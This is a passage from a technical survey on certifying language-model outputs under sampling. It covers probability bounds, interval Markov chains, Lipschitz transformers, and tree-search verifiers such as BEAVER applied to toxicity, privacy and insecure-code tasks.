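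A verifier can handle the jump by keeping a set of candidate tokens at each step. Under top-k sampling, it may exclude a token if at least k others provably have higher logits at every input in the region. Under nucleus sampling, it may exclude a token if the tokens that provably outrank it have a total probability of at least p throughout the region. But these sets are large even when the region is a single point. With 50 tokens kept at each of 20 steps, one input can produce about 10³⁴ texts, whereas greedy decoding would produce one.

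*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses a similar cutoff to keep the analysis of a fixed prompt manageable. Its tool, LLMCHECKER, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, up to a maximum number of tokens. For the Gemma model, the paper suggests a threshold of 0.9 and a maximum of three tokens. LLMCHECKER assigns the remaining probability to an end state that stands for all other continuations, without rescaling the probabilities of the kept tokens. A result that biased text has probability zero therefore holds only for texts made of the kept tokens, and a decoder that samples from the full distribution can still produce biased text through the omitted continuations.

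### The probability of a fixed text

For a fixed text y₁, …, y_T, the probability at input z is

P(y₁, …, y_T | z) = P(y₁ | z) · P(y₂ | z, y₁) · … · P(y_T | z, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

Each factor is a softmax value computed from logits that are continuous in z, so the product is continuous too. There are finitely many texts up to the length limit, so the total probability of the unsafe ones is also continuous, even though the oracle returns only yes or no.

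*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the same contrast for classifiers. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output changes by at most L times the change in its input. A classifier's scores can have this property, but its label cannot unless it is constant, because the label jumps at the decision boundary. With sampling, verification depends on the scores instead of the label. If the probability of an unsafe text is below the permitted level at the centre, it stays below that level in a small enough region around the centre, even if two tokens are exactly tied at the centre.

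To bound the probability of a fixed text, the verifier feeds the text's own tokens into the decoder as known vectors, so there is no argmax to pass through. At each step, the log-probability of the token yₜ is

−log(1 + sum over all other tokens j of exp(ℓⱼ − ℓ_yₜ)),

so bounds on the logit differences give bounds on the probability. These are the same differences that a proof of constant text needs, but they no longer have to have a particular sign. In the example, the probability of A lies in [0.475, 0.574]. If the logits are the same at every step, the probability of AA lies in [0.226, 0.330].

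Multiplying the bounds for each step can give a loose result because all steps share the same z. Suppose token A has logit z at step 1 and −z at step 2. The separate bounds allow AA a probability between 0.202 and 0.302, while the true range is [0.244, 0.25]. A verifier can reduce this looseness by bounding each log-probability with a linear function of z and adding these functions before it looks for the worst input.

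### Adding up many texts

There are usually far too many unsafe texts to bound individually, and even when one can list them, adding their separate upper bounds gives too loose a bound. In the example, the probability of A is at most 0.574 and that of B is at most 0.525. These maxima occur at opposite ends of the region, so their sum, 1.099, exceeds 1. Over all texts of T tokens, the upper bounds sum to 1.099ᵀ, or about 114 for 50 tokens, although the true total is always 1.

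This makes even simple proofs fail. Suppose a text is unsafe if its last token is B. The probability that a text is unsafe is then at most 0.525 at any length, but the summed bounds exceed 1 for texts of eight or more tokens.

Interval Markov chains solve this problem. A Markov chain moves between states at random, with a given probability for each transition. For a decoder, the states are prefixes and each transition appends a token. An interval Markov chain gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single value. As *Parametric Verification* (2019) explains, choosing the probability of one transition restricts the probabilities of the others from the same state, because they must add up to 1. Valid probabilities exist if the lower bounds sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1. Here the lower bounds sum to 0.901 and the upper bounds to 1.099, so the condition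 holds.

The verifier gives each finished text the value 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, then works backwards. At every earlier prefix, it finds the worst probabilities the intervals allow. It starts with every token at its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability, beginning with the token whose continuation has the highest value.

For example, suppose three tokens have the intervals and values below. The lower bounds sum to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 of the probability to distribute. Adding 0.15 to C brings it to its upper bound, and the other 0.1 goes to B.

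| Token | Interval | Value of continuation | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | [0.5, 0.7] | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| B | [0.2, 0.4] | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | [0.05, 0.2] | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The value of the prefix is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.135, compared with 0.147 if every token took its upper bound. In the example with B as the unsafe last token, this method gives exactly 0.525 at every length. Prefixes only grow, so the chain has no cycles and one backward pass is enough. PRISM, a widely used model checker, supports interval chains, according to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024).

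The interval chain's bounds are still somewhat loose because an adversary can choose the probabilities at different prefixes independently, whereas in a decoder a single z determines them all. For example, when A has logit z at step 1 and −z at step 2, the interval chain allows AA a probability of 0.302, which no single z can produce. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (2018) distinguishes two readings of the intervals, in which the adversary either picks new probabilities at every step or picks one ordinary chain at the start. Both readings give the same result for a tree of prefixes, because the decoder visits each prefix at most once, so neither removes the looseness.

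The chain also needs a state for every prefix. With a vocabulary of realistic size, the verifier can explore only a small part of the tree of prefixes and has to account for the rest.

### Fixing the random noise

Fixing the Gumbel noise that the sampler adds to each logit turns sampling back into an argmax. Once the sampler has drawn the noise for all steps, z alone determines the text.

In the two-token example, the decoder picks A when z exceeds a random threshold c, the noise for B minus the noise for A. The threshold falls between −0.1 and 0.3 with probability 0.574 − 0.475 = 0.099. In the other 90.1% of draws, every point in the region produces the same token. Over 20 steps with independent noise, every point produces the same text in about 12% of draws. In the other 88%, at least one step has a tie inside the region, and the verifier needs the same case splits as in greedy decoding.

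This matters when the random seed is known, because an attacker may then choose the input after seeing the noise. Suppose the text AB is unsafe and both steps have logit z for A. At any fixed z, the probability of AB is at most 0.25, but the probability of drawing noise for which some z in the region produces AB is 0.297. A bound on the probability at each input therefore does not protect a system whose seed the attacker knows.

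Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, bound a different probability, which comes from random inputs to a deterministic network. They divide the input space into boxes, use bound propagation to prove some boxes safe and others unsafe, and add up the probabilities of each group. The total probability of the undecided boxes is the gap between the lower and upper bounds, and splitting those boxes further narrows it. The bounds hold with certainty, unlike an estimate from samples. On a benchmark from the ACAS Xu aircraft controller, their tool took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier one.

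Extending this method to sampling by treating the noise as an extra random input would violate the assumption of Boetius et al. that the network is Lipschitz, because the sampled token is not a continuous function of the noise. The number of random inputs would also grow with the length of the text, and the problem is #P-hard in general (at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula).

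### A bound that needs no list of texts

A verifier can compare whole distributions instead of enumerating texts. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It equals 1 minus their overlap, which is the sum over all outcomes of the smaller of the two probabilities.

Take two inputs, and suppose that after every prefix their next-token distributions are at most d apart. The overlap at each step is then at least 1 − d. The two inputs give a text y the probabilities P(y) = p₁p₂…p_T and Q(y) = q₁q₂…q_T. The smaller of these products is at least the product of the smaller factors:

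min(P(y), Q(y)) ≥ min(p₁, q₁) · min(p₂, q₂) · … · min(p_T, q_T).

Now add up both sides over all texts. Summing over the last token gives a factor of at least 1 − d, whatever the prefix. Doing the same for each earlier token gives an overlap of at least (1 − d)ᵀ, so the distance between the two text distributions is at most

1 − (1 − d)ᵀ.

For 100 tokens, this bound is 0.095 at d = 0.001 and 0.634 at d = 0.01. If the unsafe probability is 0.01 at the centre of the region, and d is at most 0.001 between the centre and every other input, then the unsafe probability is at most 0.01 + 0.095 = 0.105 anywhere in the region. The verifier does not have to bound the oracle, because the argument holds for every possible set of unsafe texts.

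No better bound follows from d alone. Suppose the decoder always produces A on one input, and on another produces B with probability d at every step and A otherwise. Over T steps, the second input gives all As with probability (1 − d)ᵀ, so the distance between the two text distributions is exactly 1 − (1 − d)ᵀ.

Bounds on the logits give an upper bound on d. Nair proves that the softmax is Lipschitz with constant 1/2 when the same norm measures the changes in logits and probabilities. With the norm that sums absolute changes, d is therefore at most a quarter of the total change in the logits. If 50,000 logits each move by 0.002, this gives a useless bound of 25.

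A direct argument gives a tighter bound. Let η be the largest change in any logit, and take any set S of tokens. The log-odds of S equal the log-sum-exp of the logits in S minus the log-sum-exp of the logits outside S. Each term changes by at most η, so the log-odds change by at most 2η. A probability changes by at most a quarter of the change in its log-odds, so d ≤ η/2 for any vocabulary size.

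At temperature T, the limit is η/(2T). At a temperature of 0.01, the probability of A in the two-token example ranges from 0.00005 to almost 1. Sampling at a very low temperature is therefore about as hard to verify as greedy decoding.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives a tighter bound for long texts. It is the average, under one distribution, of the log ratio of the two probabilities. By its chain rule, the divergence between two text distributions is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to analyse token-by-token samplers. If no logit moves by more than η, the divergence at each step is at most η²/2 by Hoeffding's lemma, so the total over T steps is at most Tη²/2. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by the square root of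 half the divergence, so the distance is at most η√T/2.

| Largest logit change η | Tokens | Bound from overlap | Bound from KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 100 | 0.095 | 0.010 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 0.634 | 0.100 |
| 0.002 | 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.032 |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | above 0.999 | 0.316 |

The KL bound grows with the square root of the length because it uses more information than the overlap bound. In the overlap bound's worst case, a token goes from probability zero to probability d, which a small change in the logits cannot cause.

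Both bounds are additive, so they are loose for rare events. An additive bound of 0.01 allows an unsafe probability of one in a million to become about ten thousand times as large. A bound on the ratio is more useful here. If no logit changes by more than η, no token's log-probability changes by more than 2η, so the probability of any text of T tokens, or any set of such texts, changes by a factor of at most exp(2ηT). For 100 tokens and η = 0.002, the factor is 1.49, so one in a million becomes at most 1.5 in a million.

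### Sensitivity bounds for every prefix

The limit on d or η has to hold after every prefix, including improbable ones. Bound propagation handles one prefix at a time, and a decoder with a 50,000-token vocabulary has about 10⁴⁶⁵ prefixes of 99 tokens. A verifier can avoid enumerating them only if it has a bound on the network's sensitivity that holds for all prefixes at once, such as a Lipschitz constant. The same constant, used with the margin test that Murray starts from, would also certify greedy text from a single ordinary run.

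Standard attention has no such constant, because the slope of a query–key product with respect to one factor equals the other factor, which can be arbitrarily large. If the inputs to attention are bounded, a constant exists, but *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) notes that it grows with the square root of the sequence length. Layer normalisation keeps those inputs bounded, but it divides by the spread of a token's coordinates. Its own sensitivity therefore grows without limit as the spread goes to zero, unless the implementation adds a small positive number to the variance.

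Researchers have therefore changed the architecture. One variant replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), its bound no longer depends on the size of the input, but it still depends on the sequence length. The LipsFormer transformer uses cosine similarity instead, and also replaces layer normalisation and the residual connections. Even with Nair's improved softmax constant, the proved bound for one of its attention layers contains a term that grows with the square of the sequence length. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) presents a transformer with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the query when the context is fixed, and a finite constant in the context. A prompt that later tokens attend to is part of the context, so the constant of 1 does not apply when the prompt is the uncertain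 input.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept language models within a chosen Lipschitz bound throughout training. They removed layer normalisation, scaled down the attention scores, replaced each residual sum with a weighted average and limited the size of every weight matrix after each training step. To compute the bound, they first bounded how large the activations in each layer can become, then went through the layers in order, multiplying or averaging the sensitivities. The table shows their results for 145-million-parameter models on internet text, where accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

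| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tightest weight limit | 10 | 21.2% |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
| Medium weight limit | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Loosest weight limit, four times the training text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Ordinary model | none | 39.4% |

A smaller model trained on Shakespeare did better. It had a bound below 2 and reached a lower loss than a published baseline, though Newhouse et al. warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. On internet text, no model in the table has both a useful bound and competitive accuracy.

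Even a bound of 10 certifies very little. Newhouse and colleagues measure changes by their root mean square (RMS) over the coordinates, so with 50,000 logits, a single logit can move by up to 224 times the RMS change. A bound of 10 therefore guarantees η ≤ 0.002 only if the embeddings move by at most 0.0000009 in RMS, while their own RMS size is up to 1. With a bound of 10²⁶⁴, the permitted change is too small for a computer to distinguish the new embeddings from the original ones.

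These bounds are probably far above the true sensitivity. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, which suggests that the bounded model operates far from the worst case. A tighter analysis might lower the bound considerably, but nobody has shown how far. Brau and colleagues warn that a Lipschitz bound can also be too small, because power iteration, a common way to compute the norm of a weight matrix, approaches the true value from below and gives an underestimate if stopped early. Newhouse and colleagues use power iteration in some of their weight limits, so a sound certificate would need a separate check of the norms.

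Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

Measurements of ordinary models are more encouraging. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) added small random changes to the embeddings of prompts from mathematics, coding and science benchmarks. It measured how far the next-token distribution moved and how much the log-likelihood of a greedy continuation changed, and it treats smooth dependence on the embeddings as a realistic assumption. These measurements don't establish a worst-case guarantee, because random changes rarely point in the most harmful direction, which a certificate has to cover.

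A weaker guarantee does not require covering every prefix. The chain rule weights each prefix by its probability under one of the two inputs, so improbable prefixes contribute little. Similarly, the total variation distance between the text distributions is at most the sum of the expected distances at each step. A verifier could sample texts at the centre of the region, use bound propagation to bound the change in the next-token distribution along each text, and average the results. The resulting bound would hold with a stated confidence instead of certainty, and it would still be loose wherever the attention bounds are loose.

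## Can the tree of possible outputs be searched with sound bounds?

If the input is one fixed prompt instead of a region, a single forward pass gives the probability of every token that can follow a prefix. A verifier can then build the tree of possible texts by following the most probable branches, and count everything it has not explored as undecided. This gives a sound interval for the probability that a sampled text satisfies the oracle, without bound propagation.

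### Exploring the most probable prefixes first

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Its verifier stores each explored prefix and its probability in a token trie, a tree in which each node is a prefix and each edge adds one token.

The leaves of the trie make up the frontier. Some leaves are finished texts that satisfy the oracle, and others are finished texts that violate it. The rest are unresolved, either because the model could still continue the text or because the oracle has not yet checked it. The probabilities of all leaves add up to 1, so the probability P of a satisfying text obeys

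satisfying mass ≤ P ≤ satisfying mass + unresolved mass,

where "mass" is the total probability of a group of leaves.

Suppose the oracle accepts polite texts, a text has at most two tokens, and the trie has three leaves. The finished text "Thanks" is polite and has probability 0.5, the finished text "Rubbish" is rude and has probability 0.2, and the unfinished prefix "Well" has probability 0.3. The probability of a polite text is then between 0.5 and 0.8. One forward pass on "Well" shows that "done" follows with probability 0.8, so "Well done" has probability 0.24 and the other continuations have a total probability of 0.06. Once the oracle accepts "Well done", the lower bound rises to 0.74. The upper bound stays at 0.8 because the other continuations may also be polite.

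At each step, BEAVER picks the unresolved leaf with the highest probability. If the leaf is a prefix, BEAVER runs one forward pass and adds the possible next tokens as new leaves. This leaves both bounds unchanged, because the probabilities of the new leaves add up to that of the old one. If the leaf is a finished text, BEAVER queries the oracle. The query moves one of the bounds and requires no forward pass of the language model. The interval therefore never widens, and a user can stop the search at any time and still have valid bounds.

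Without a time limit, the search ends when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a tolerance ε. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier that expands one prefix per forward pass can reach this point in fewer passes than BEAVER. A text is never more probable than any of its prefixes, so every such verifier has to expand all the prefixes with a probability above ε, and BEAVER expands only those. However, the theorem does not limit the width of the interval. A thousand unresolved leaves with a probability of 0.0005 each are all below a tolerance of 0.001, but together they make the interval 0.5 wide.

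Modern vocabularies have around 150,000 tokens, so to keep the search practical, BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable tokens at each expansion, or fewer if a smaller set already covers 99% of the probability. It adds the probability of the dropped tokens to the upper bound, which keeps the interval sound. In each of the three tasks described below, the dropped tokens widened the interval by at most 0.024 on average.

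The second shortcut applies when violations are permanent. If a text violates the property as soon as it contains a banned word, BEAVER can reject the prefix that ends in that word along with all its continuations. Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that writes shell commands and an oracle that rejects commands such as "rm", which deletes files. Checking only finished texts gives the interval [0.58, 0.91] after eight forward passes. Checking prefixes lowers the upper bound to 0.83 and takes three fewer passes.

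### What BEAVER proved about short responses

The experiments tested five instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the privacy task, the model completes a list of email addresses, and the oracle checks for any of 3,294 real addresses from the leaked Enron emails. In the code task, it continues a C or C++ program, and the oracle applies a set of rules for insecure code. In the toxicity task, it finishes an offensive sentence, and the oracle is Detoxify, a trained classifier. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined a request with a system prompt designed to provoke a violation. Responses were limited to 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the other two.

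Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if a sampled response satisfies the oracle with probability at least 0.9, and risky otherwise. If the interval contains 0.9, the prompt remains undecided. They compare BEAVER with a verifier that samples complete responses and adds the probability of each new one to the satisfying or violating mass. That method is also sound, but repeated responses don't tighten its bounds, and it recomputes the prefixes that responses share.

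The table shows the results for toxicity, with bounds on the probability of a non-toxic response averaged over all 300 prompts.

| Model | Mean bounds, BEAVER | Mean bounds, sampling | Open prompts, BEAVER | Open prompts, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | [0.684, 0.908] | [0.654, 0.997] | 104 | 158 |
| Gemma-3-12B | [0.031, 0.317] | [0.020, 0.954] | 18 | 248 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | [0.004, 0.394] | [0.002, 0.977] | 38 | 268 |
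| Qwen3-30B-A3B | [0.566, 0.786] | [0.552, 0.996] | 133 | 232 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | [0.022, 0.237] | [0.011, 0.972] | 20 | 266 |

For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER used an average of 595 forward passes per prompt, compared with 2,166 for sampling. Over all five models, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as sampling did, with less than a quarter of the passes. Comparing mean bounds slightly favours BEAVER, because the sampling verifier stops once it has classified a prompt, even if more passes would narrow the interval. This has little effect on the Gemma comparison, because sampling reached its limit of 2,500 passes on 248 of the 300 prompts without classifying them.

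The advantage was smaller on code, where BEAVER proved 1.2 times as many prompts risky with about two thirds of the passes. It also left 46% of the 1,500 combinations of model and prompt undecided (694), compared with 21% for toxicity and 6% for privacy. The privacy task is easy because a model that completes an address puts most of its probability on a few candidates. BEAVER used 15 to 26 passes per prompt on that task, and sampling reached nearly the same verdicts with about 13 times as many passes.

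With a threshold of 0.9, proving a prompt safe is harder than proving it risky. The verifier can prove risk by finding violating texts with a total probability above 0.1, but to prove safety it has to find satisfying texts with a total probability of at least 0.9, which means exploring nearly the whole distribution.

In a separate experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning chains (the text a reasoning model writes before its answer) and ran BEAVER on the answers. In the toxicity task, 301 chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking contained a decision to refuse. BEAVER proved nine of the answers risky and only one safe. It could not settle the other 291 because a refusal can be phrased in many ways, each with a probability below ε. The experiment didn't search the space of reasoning chains, so each proof covers only the answers that can follow one sampled chain. How often such chains occur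 is a statistical estimate.

The guarantees apply only to the verified weights, the prompts tested, sampling at temperature 1 and responses up to the length limit. A response that reached the limit counted as finished, so a model judged "safe" could still become toxic at token 33. Wadhwa and colleagues add that BEAVER needs access to next-token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a model behind an ordinary API, and that a proof depends on its oracle being correct. They also mention that the server returned slightly different probabilities from run to run. BEAVER doesn't account for rounding errors, so its interval is sound for the returned probabilities but could be slightly off for another run.

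A proof took about two minutes per prompt on code and toxicity, with 32 prompts running at once. For toxicity, Detoxify accounted for 73% of that time, because BEAVER called it on every node of the trie.

### How the cost grows with length

For a fixed tolerance ε, the number of prefixes BEAVER expands grows at most linearly with the length limit L. Different prefixes of the same length are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and fewer than 1/ε of them can have a probability above ε. With L possible lengths, BEAVER therefore expands fewer than L/ε prefixes. For L = 32 and ε = 0.001, this limit is 32,000, while the averages in the experiments were about 1,140 for code and 540 for toxicity.

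But a fixed tolerance gives weaker bounds as texts get longer. Suppose a decoder chooses between two tokens with equal probability at each of 20 steps. With ε = 0.001, BEAVER expands every prefix of up to nine tokens, which takes 1,023 forward passes. Each ten-token prefix has probability 1/1,024, which is below the tolerance, so the search stops before reaching any finished text. Unless the oracle can reject prefixes, the interval is still [0, 1]. An exact answer would take 1,048,575 passes.

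The general rule depends on entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next token. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of one bit. If the entropy averages h bits per token, a typical text of L tokens has a probability of about 2^(−hL), so roughly 2^(hL) texts make up most of the distribution. To close the gap, ε must fall to about 2^(−hL), and the limit L/ε then grows exponentially with L.

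The classical theorem behind this estimate assumes a stationary process, and language models are not stationary. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) relies on a version without that assumption. As a text gets longer, its average negative log-probability per token approaches the average entropy of the next-token distributions along that text. This entropy can vary between texts, so some are much easier to find than others. BEAVER finds the probable texts first, which is why its bounds tighten quickly at the start. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on toxicity, the mean upper bound fell to about 0.79 within the first few dozen passes and was still 0.786 at the end.

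Yang and colleagues also measured how many ways a text can plausibly continue. Their branching factor is 2^h, the number of equally probable tokens that would give the same average entropy, h, as the model's output. They sampled 50 texts per prompt and found that instruction tuning and preference training reduce the factor by two to five times overall, and can reduce it from 12 to 1.2 at the beginning of a response. The factor also tends to decline as a text gets longer.

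The table shows what some of their measurements would imply for the number of typical texts if the branching factor stayed constant.

| Setting | Branching factor | Typical texts of 32 tokens | Typical texts of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) | 1.23 | 750 | 10⁹ |
| Science questions, base model (Llama-3.1-8B) | 1.35 | 15,000 | 10¹³ |
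| Stories, after preference training | 2.17 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10³³ |
| Stories, before instruction tuning | 4.05 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10⁶⁰ |

These figures are probably too low for a verifier like BEAVER. Yang and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which removes up to a tenth of the probability at each step, and their measurements on science questions also used a temperature of 0.6. BEAVER has to account for the whole distribution at temperature 1. BEAVER's prompts may also be less predictable than ordinary ones, and Yang and colleagues found that unexpected or adversarial content in the context raises the branching factor.

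Reasoning models have a low branching factor, but they write long texts. If the branching factor stayed constant at 1.23, a chain of 1,000 tokens would have about 10⁹⁰ typical versions.

Wadhwa and colleagues measured how the interval narrows with the tolerance by running Qwen3-4B to ε = 0.0001.

| Task | Tolerance ε | Mean width of the interval | Open prompts out of 300 | Forward passes per prompt |
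|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.01 | 0.393 | 176 | 219 |
| Code | 0.001 | 0.247 | 143 | 1,161 |
| Code | 0.0001 | 0.153 | 99 | 6,126 |
| Toxicity | 0.01 | 0.268 | 118 | 82 |
| Toxicity | 0.001 | 0.224 | 103 | 561 |
| Toxicity | 0.0001 | 0.178 | 95 | 4,068 |

Each tenfold reduction in ε takes five to seven times as many passes but narrows the toxicity interval by only about 0.045. If both trends continued, halving the last interval's width to 0.09 would take two more reductions and about 200,000 passes per prompt, for responses of at most 32 tokens.

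A different search order cannot remove this computational burden, but it can change which prompts get a verdict. On code with Qwen3-4B, a rule that also favours branches where it has found violations proved 73 prompts safe and 105 risky, compared with 54 and 103 for BEAVER's usual rule, but used 30% more passes. This does not contradict the optimality theorem, which concerns the tolerance and not the number of verdicts.

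A violation that later tokens cannot undo can also make long texts easier to verify. If a model uses a banned word near the beginning of a response with probability 0.2, the verifier can prove the prompt risky after a few passes, however long the response might become. The verifier has no matching shortcut for proving safety when a later token can still violate the property.

### Markov chains for small decoders

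Spieker and colleagues obtain a similar interval using probabilistic model checking. They build a Markov chain of prefixes and use PRISM to compute the probability of reaching a state with a given property.

Their extraction works through the tree level by level instead of choosing the most probable leaf. A token gets its own state if its probability is at least 0.5%. Less probable tokens all lead to a single "low probability" state, as do paths whose total probability falls below 0.0001. Two other states collect texts that break the output grammar and texts that reach the limit of 20 tokens. None of these three states has outgoing transitions. The extraction never rescales the probabilities of the tokens it keeps.

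The soundness theorem follows from this bookkeeping. Let φ be a property of finished texts, such as "the steps are in the right order". Every finished path in the chain is a real output with its original probability, so the chain cannot overestimate φ. The only probability missing from the chain is in the three collecting states, and at worst all of it belongs to texts that satisfy φ. Therefore

P_chain(φ) ≤ P_model(φ) ≤ P_chain(φ) + collected probability.

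The upper bound can exclude the probability of ungrammatical texts, because no continuation can make them valid. The remaining collected probability plays the same role as the unresolved mass in BEAVER.

The main test case was the small GPT-2 model that plans manufacturing steps. It has four layers and a 53-token vocabulary. Its developers released versions trained on 1% to 70% of the data. Spieker and colleagues built one chain for each part in the test sets.

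| Share of data used for training | States per chain (mean) | Probability of complete plans in the chain | Probability in the "low probability" state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 933.6 | 0.128 | 0.863 |
| 5% | 55.4 | 0.629 | 0.371 |
| 10% | 16.3 | 0.845 | 0.155 |
| 30% | 16.2 | 0.949 | 0.051 |
| 70% | 18.0 | 0.974 | 0.026 |

The chain shrinks from 934 states with 1% of the data to 16 with 10%, because the model becomes more certain. With 10%, nearly every chain is a single path ending in one plan. With 1%, the chain covers only 13% of the probability despite its size. An uncertain decoder therefore takes more computation to analyse and still gives a wider interval, as expected from the entropy argument.

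Some of the missing probability is hard to recover even for a well-trained model. On a sample of 200 parts, Spieker and colleagues lowered the token threshold for the 70% model from 0.5% to 0.01%. The probability of complete plans rose only from 0.975 to 0.981, and about 1.9% remained uncovered at the lowest cutoffs they tried. They attribute this to alternative completions that are each very improbable. Refinement, which expands the most important pruned branches, helped more in the middle of the range. After five rounds, the median uncovered probability fell from 0.048 to 0.035 for the 30% model, but only from 0.929 to 0.919 for the 1% model.

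The interval also limits what one can conclude when the chain contains no violation. With 10% or more of the data, every plan in the chains had its steps in the right order. But with 10%, the "low probability" state held 15.5% of the probability on average, and under the theorem, all of it could belong to misordered plans. With 70%, this upper limit on the average probability of a misordered plan falls to 2.6%.

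Spieker and colleagues ran the same program on a model that writes molecules in a text notation, with 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. A chemistry program served as the oracle, checking whether each molecule was valid. The chains had 13,150 states on average. Building one took about eight minutes on a laptop and checking it took another 43 seconds, whereas each manufacturing chain took less than a second. For 90 of the 200 prompts, the chain contained at least one valid molecule. In those chains, complete texts accounted for 0.248 of the probability on average and valid molecules for 0.084, so about two thirds of the probability of complete texts belonged to invalid molecules.

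### Truncated trees and one-sided bounds

The results of LLMCHECKER, the tool by Gross and colleagues, hold only for texts made of the tokens it keeps. These texts account for less of the total probability as length grows. If the tool keeps 90% of the probability at each step, they may account for as little as 35% of the probability at ten tokens and 12% at twenty. Coverage can be lower still if the tool reaches its limit on the number of tokens per step before it reaches 90%. Adding the omitted probability to the upper bound would turn the result into a sound interval, as in the theorem of Spieker and colleagues.

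Nazeri and colleagues compute only a lower bound on the probability that a fixed prompt leads to a harmful text. To guide their search for harmful texts, they average the model's hidden states over 64 harmful responses and over 64 harmless ones, then take the difference between the averages as a direction. The search prioritizes prefixes that are probable and whose hidden states point in that direction. If the direction is misleading, the search finds fewer harmful texts, but the bound remains sound because it adds up the probabilities of only those texts that the oracle has rejected.

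In response to one request for help hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct produced no harmful text in ordinary sampling. With the same budget of 1,000 tokens, the directed search proved that the probability of harmful text is at least 4 × 10⁻⁸ when the decoder samples from the 20 most probable tokens at temperature 1. Ordinary sampling gave a statistical upper limit of 0.092 at 95% confidence, so the two bounds are six orders of magnitude apart. The lower bound proves that the model can produce harmful text for this request, but a bound of this kind cannot show that a prompt is safe.

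Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented this method and tested it on 50 toxicity prompts with Gemma-3-12B. It proved 20 of them risky, meaning that violations have a total probability above 10%, compared with 47 for BEAVER. That threshold suits a search of the most probable texts. Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer events, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well it finds them.

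### From one prompt to a region

All these methods start from a fixed prompt, so none of their guarantees covers a continuous region of latent vectors or prompt embeddings.

If the set of inputs is small, one can check each input. The manufacturing model accepts only 7,840 part descriptions, and Spieker and colleagues report results across its whole test set. When they used 30% of the data for training, they proved for 97% of the test parts that a sampled plan has the right order with probability at least 0.9. When they used 50% or more, they proved this for every test part.

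For larger sets of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sample at random. From the 300 toxicity prompts, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the prompts in that distribution are risky for Gemma-3-12B. This describes how common risky prompts are, but a guarantee for a region must hold for every input in it. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a random sample of 300 contains none of them about 74% of the time.

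Tree search and bound propagation can be combined in principle. A verifier would explore the tree at the centre of the region, then use bound propagation to limit how far the logits can move at each prefix it explored. Suppose no logit moves by more than η at any prefix along the resolved texts. By the ratio bound given earlier for sampled texts, a text of up to T tokens then keeps at least a fraction exp(−2ηT) of its probability. This gives, for every input in the region,

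exp(−2ηT) · S ≤ P ≤ 1 − exp(−2ηT) · U,

where S is the satisfying mass and U the violating mass at the centre. Nothing has to be known about unexplored prefixes, because the bounds already allow for either outcome there. An interval Markov chain over the explored prefixes could be tighter.

For example, suppose the search at the centre gives [0.7, 0.9] for texts of up to 32 tokens. With η = 0.002, the interval for the whole region is [0.62, 0.91]. With η = 0.02, it is [0.19, 0.97], which is almost useless. The verifier would also have to run bound propagation once for each explored prefix, which means hundreds of runs per prompt at the tolerances above. BEAVER's forward passes work on models with dozens of layers, but attention bounds lost much of their precision after three layers in the sentiment experiments described earlier.

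## Can generated text be certified without propagating bounds through the decoder?

A verifier can also treat the decoder as a black box by running it many times, having an oracle label each finished text and counting the labels. No bound has to pass through attention or the argmax, so the size of the model affects only the running time. The result holds only with a stated confidence, whereas tree search gives bounds that hold with certainty.

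### Repeated sampling

Suppose the prompts come from a fixed distribution, which may be a single prompt with randomly sampled responses. Each run either violates the property or doesn't. Let p be the unknown probability of a violation. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of violations in n independent runs differs from p by more than ε with probability at most

2·exp(−2nε²).

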